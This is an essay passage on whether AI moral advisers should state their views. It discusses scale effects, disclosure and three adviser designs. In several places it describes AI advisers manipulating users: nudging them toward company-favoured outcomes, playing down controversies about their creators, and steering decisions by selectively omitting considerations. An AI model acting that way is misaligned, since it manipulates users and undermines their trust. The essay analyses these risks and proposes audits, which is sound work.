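The lesson about settled questions is harder to apply to an AI adviser than to a teacher, because a teacher works in one country. A chatbot may have users in places where same-sex couples can marry and in places where gay sex is a crime. If its developer relies on public values to decide which questions are settled, the developer has to choose which public's values to use. Evidence about the climate is the same in every country, so a developer can treat questions about it the same way everywhere.

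Whether a user asked for an opinion matters with AI advisers, as it does with human ones, because a user who asks has at least chosen to hear it. In a survey described in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted it to "leave the decision to the human." Others worried about bias introduced by designers, companies, governments or religious bodies. The objection about leaving decisions to humans is strongest against unrequested opinions, but the worry about bias applies equally to requested ones.

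A request is also weaker evidence of what a user wants when asking is easy. Katie sees her genetic counselor once or twice and has probably thought about what to ask. A chatbot user can ask "Am I wrong?" every night. Each answer may make it more tempting to ask again, and the user may eventually be asking out of habit. The wording can be ambiguous too. A man who types "What should I do about my marriage?" may want a verdict or a list of options, and the adviser can ask him which.

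An AI adviser can state the limits of its view more easily than a person can. The German geneticist needed five unpaid minutes to explain that his or her own choice might be wrong for the parents, whereas a chatbot can add two sentences almost instantly. But users learn very little from a standard warning that the model can make mistakes. Fisher and colleagues also cite experimental evidence that biased models can influence even people who know about the bias.

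Stating a specific limit is probably more useful. If the adviser writes, "I've heard only your side, and your wife might describe the past year very differently," the man could check by asking her. The adviser could also say which of his statements mattered most to its answer, so that he can correct any it misunderstood.

### What "I would" means without a life

When a genetic counselor says, "I would have the test," she is predicting what she would do in a situation that she or someone close to her could face. An AI adviser can't become pregnant or lose a spouse. If it tells a man, "I would leave her," it has no comparable life on which to base the prediction, and he will probably hear a recommendation. A more honest answer would be, "From what you've told me, leaving seems to fit your priorities better."

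This difference makes most of the research on therapist self-disclosure a poor guide for AI developers. Clients often respond well to therapists who reveal an experience similar to their own, but a chatbot that claimed to have been through a divorce would be lying. Moral views depend less on personal experience. Someone who has never married can still have good reasons to think that promises should usually be kept, and a user can examine those reasons whether they come from a person or a program.

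Some reasons for human reticence also don't carry over to AI. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes a prompt that lets a model decline to share its political opinions, "just as any person might" in a professional setting. But a therapist who won't say how he votes may be protecting his privacy or his job. An AI adviser doesn't have a private life or a career in the same sense, so the case for its reticence has to depend mainly on how its opinions would affect users, a reason which is also given in the prompt.

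Users may also take an AI adviser to be more objective than it is. In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026), who work at an AI company, argue that people experience a chatbot's advice as neutral and understanding even though no one is clearly answerable for it. The last claim goes too far, since a company decides to offer the chatbot. But they cite a study that supports part of their concern. Participants rated ChatGPT's answers to 50 personal dilemmas as more balanced, empathetic and helpful than those of newspaper advice columnists.

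The same participants said they would still rather take their own problems to a human, so their trust in the chatbot was limited. The risk is that users can recognize a balanced tone more easily than they can check whether the content is balanced. An answer can repeatedly use "on the other hand" and still omit the consideration that would have changed the user's mind.

### Many positions from one source

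An AI adviser can present different views faster than a human can. Joel Kushner, the teacher who argued both sides of the abortion debate, spent a day on each. A chatbot can write a case for each of six positions in about a minute and expand any that interest the user. This makes withholding a verdict less frustrating, because the user gets substantial arguments instead.

But one model writes all six, and Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, warn that such a system may draw on a narrow range of moral perspectives and only appear pluralistic. A developer could check for this by asking people who hold each position whether they would be happy to have the model's case made on their behalf.

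The company behind the model also has more control over it than an employer has over a counselor. A counselor who disagrees with her clinic can tell a client so, but a company can train the same preference into every copy of its adviser. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) considers a company that programs its adviser to nudge users toward whatever benefits the company or its partners, even against the users' ethical commitments. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies involving their creators.

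The views can also change without warning. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one no longer accommodated liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. A long-term therapy client would probably notice if the therapist's attitude changed that much over a weekend, but a chatbot user may not even know that the model has been updated.

Erler and Müller suggest that independent bodies could certify AI advisers, and that an adviser should always justify its recommendations in detail. Users can spot a bad argument in a justification, but they can't tell from it whether the adviser left out a good one.

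The more capable an adviser is, the more it can influence a decision by what it leaves out. A counselor who knows ten relevant considerations and has time to mention five can choose among 252 sets. An AI adviser choosing five from 20 has 15,504 possible sets. If it can also predict how a particular user will react to each consideration, it can select the set most likely to lead to a certain decision without writing anything false.

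A rule against stating opinions wouldn't prevent this. Auditors can look for it by adapting the therapist's check on his own questions and testing the adviser with pairs of scripted users who differ only in which option they are leaning toward. The check is harder if the adviser knows a lot about each user, because the adviser can then give many innocent reasons for treating two people differently.

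### 10,000 counselors and one system

Developers often justify restraint by citing how many people their models advise. A simple calculation with hypothetical figures shows why that number matters.

Suppose 10,000 counselors have the same number of clients, and each counselor shifts his or her clients' opinion of a prenatal test by 5 points on a 100-point scale. Each counselor's direction, up or down, is random and independent of the others'. The shifts mostly cancel out, so the average shift across all clients is typically about 5/√10,000, or 0.05 points. If a single AI system advises all the same clients and shifts everyone by 5 points in one direction, the average moves by 5 points, 100 times as much.

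Each client moves by 5 points in both cases. A woman whose counselor talked her into a test has as much reason to complain as one whose chatbot did. Any extra harm is to society, where opinion can become less varied or move toward a position because one company preferred it.

Human counselors are also less independent of one another than the calculation assumes. They attend similar programs, read the same guidelines and work for health services that have already decided which tests to offer. If 60% of counselors shift their clients up by 5 points and 40% shift them down by 5, the average rises by 1 point, 20 times the figure for independent counselors. In a profession that shared a eugenic outlook, the average shift could have been much closer to 5 points.

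AI advisers don't all push users in the same direction, because several companies make them and some systems follow the user's leanings. Suppose half of a system's users start at 30 points and half at 70, and the system moves each of them 5 points further in the direction they already lean. The gap between the two groups grows from 40 points to 50, but the average stays at 50, so someone who measured only the average would conclude that the system had no effect.

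The scale argument therefore applies to any consistent push, including one that comes from which considerations an adviser presents, so it is no special reason to worry about openly stated opinions. It gives some support to seeking neutrality through a diversity of systems. But if people choose the adviser that agrees with them, diverse systems could widen the gap between groups just as a single system that mirrors each user's views would.

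### Withhold, disclose or wait

People who want AI advisers to withhold their views on open moral questions can point to several of these differences. A model's opinion may carry unearned authority, it reaches many people at once, and the user can get a good range of other opinions instead. Withholding also has fewer drawbacks for an AI adviser than for a therapist, because the AI doesn't have to appear cold to a client who has known it for years. The main objection is that the model's leanings can still affect which considerations it presents, and users who don't know those leanings will find it harder to notice this effect.

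Supporters of disclosure think users are better off knowing which way a model leans. If a model forced to choose would nearly always tell a man to stay with his wife, he would benefit from knowing this before he relies on its summary of the arguments. Disclosure also lets him dispute the model's view. However, experiments suggest that knowing about a model's bias gives people limited protection, and stating the view may itself add to the model's influence.

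Developers can partly separate these two effects by disclosing a model's leanings outside the conversation. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would break down a system's leanings by type, such as economic and social, and describe possible sources of bias. Journalists and researchers could use it to hold a company to account, even if most users never read it. The label would do little for a man who asks about his marriage, because it would describe the system's general tendencies and he wants to know about the specific answer he received.

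A compromise is for the adviser to share its view only if the user asks, and only after the user has reasoned about the question. This resembles the sociology teacher who shares an opinion after the class discussion. The user can't simply copy the adviser's answer, and has some arguments to judge it by. The user still gets an answer, which matters to someone who has considered a decision carefully and wants another opinion.

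The compromise could easily become an exam, as the counseling before a Huntington's test sometimes did. A woman who has thought about leaving her husband for three years shouldn't have to explain herself at length before a chatbot answers her. One request, such as "Tell me which way you're leaning and why," would usually be enough, and she should be free to skip it. If she asks a settled question, such as whether her husband is entitled to hit her, the adviser should answer immediately.

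Letting users reason before the adviser shares its view also does not protect them if the adviser steers their reasoning. The Hong Kong chatbot changed people's judgments while asking them for their own reasons. An adviser could lead a user to a conclusion in this way and then, when asked, say that it agrees.

I expect waiting for a request to be the best of the three policies for open personal decisions, provided the adviser would ask the same questions whichever way the user leaned.

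 That preference rests on the reasons above, since no experiment has compared the three.

### Three designs

Philosophers began designing moral advisers before chatbots became common. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposed software that gives advice based on the user's own values. A user who cares about animal welfare could ask it to recommend a restaurant, and it would process far more information about the local options than a person could. It would give advice in the form "If these are your principles, then you ought to do this." This wording avoids the problem with "I would" because it makes no claim about what the software would choose.

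The design works best when users know what they value and lack information. The man who is thinking of leaving his wife has the information he needs, but he values both keeping his promise and being happy, and he doesn't know which should come first. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that users could answer questions about various cases and the software could infer rules from their answers. But if it infers that he puts promises first, he may accept the rule because a computer found it.

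The adviser isn't entirely neutral between values either. Moral experts, whom somebody would have to choose, would set basic limits so that it wouldn't advise anyone to kill or steal. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that ideally it might even become a "persuader."

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, object that this design encourages users to defer to the software. People tend to think their own values are better than other people's, so they have little reason to question advice derived from them. If the software stopped working, they would be no better at moral reasoning than before. Giubilini and Savulescu had a partial answer. A user who enters utilitarian principles might learn that he ought to give away half his income, and then either give a third or decide that he isn't a utilitarian. Surprising advice could make some people reconsider their values,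 but others might ignore it.

Landes and colleagues prefer the Socratic assistant that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020. It starts without a fixed list of values and asks users why they believe something, what they mean by a word, and whether two of their claims are consistent. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), Lara similarly argues that AI should improve people's ability to decide reflectively instead of directly influencing their behavior.

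Landes and colleagues support this design by distinguishing authority from inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it's raining, she relies on his authority, but if he points at the window, she sees the rain for herself. They want moral advisers to be "inspiration machines" that help users see reasons for themselves, because a person who understands why stealing from a friend is wrong can handle new cases better than one who has only been told that it is.

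An adviser doesn't need a life of its own to inspire someone in this sense. In another of their examples, Rahij always jokes that Sonja has botched her statistics, and one day the joke leads her to find a real mistake. An inspiration machine can also make assertions, such as that eating steak is right because it brings the most pleasure, as long as the user treats them as claims to examine. But a question can work as an instruction, as in "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?"

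These examples count against a simple rule that advisers should ask and never tell. They also cast doubt on the paper's claim that Socratic assistants avoid the risk of deference because they work through dialogue. Users can still defer if a question lets them guess the expected answer. The argument also assumes that the goal is to make users better moral agents, but someone with one decision to make by Friday may reasonably care more about getting that decision right.

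CONSIDER, the newest of the three designs, is a prototype that Hohnen-Ford and colleagues built for divisive issues such as abortion and immigration. The user first explains a belief, the reasons for it and how strongly they hold it, then confirms or corrects the system's summary. A separate AI agent writes a profile of someone who disagrees, and another agent argues from that profile. The profile is meant to keep the arguing agent from drifting toward the user's views. Finally, the system analyzes where the two sides agreed and differed.

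CONSIDER puts the user's reasoning first, but it argues for an assigned position and never offers a view of its own. Following John Stuart Mill, it aims to help users understand their own values better, whether or not they change their minds. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues criticize studies that count a move toward the middle of a scale as success. A person whose rating on immigration moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to the chatbot.

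A tool that always opposes the user can unintentionally shift average opinion toward the minority's position when many people use it. Suppose 70% of users favor a policy, 30% oppose it, and the tool moves everyone 5 points toward the other side. The average then moves 2 points toward the minority's position (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). The shift could also go the other way if challenges harden people's convictions, as Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn they may. They also warn that users may adopt the wording of the system's summary as their own, treat the conversation as a contest, or come to prefer it to arguing with people.

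Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, but its designers haven't yet tested whether it clarifies anyone's values. A trial could also offer half of the users a stated view, along with its limits, after the analysis. A month later, researchers could compare how well users in each group explain their own position and the opposing one.
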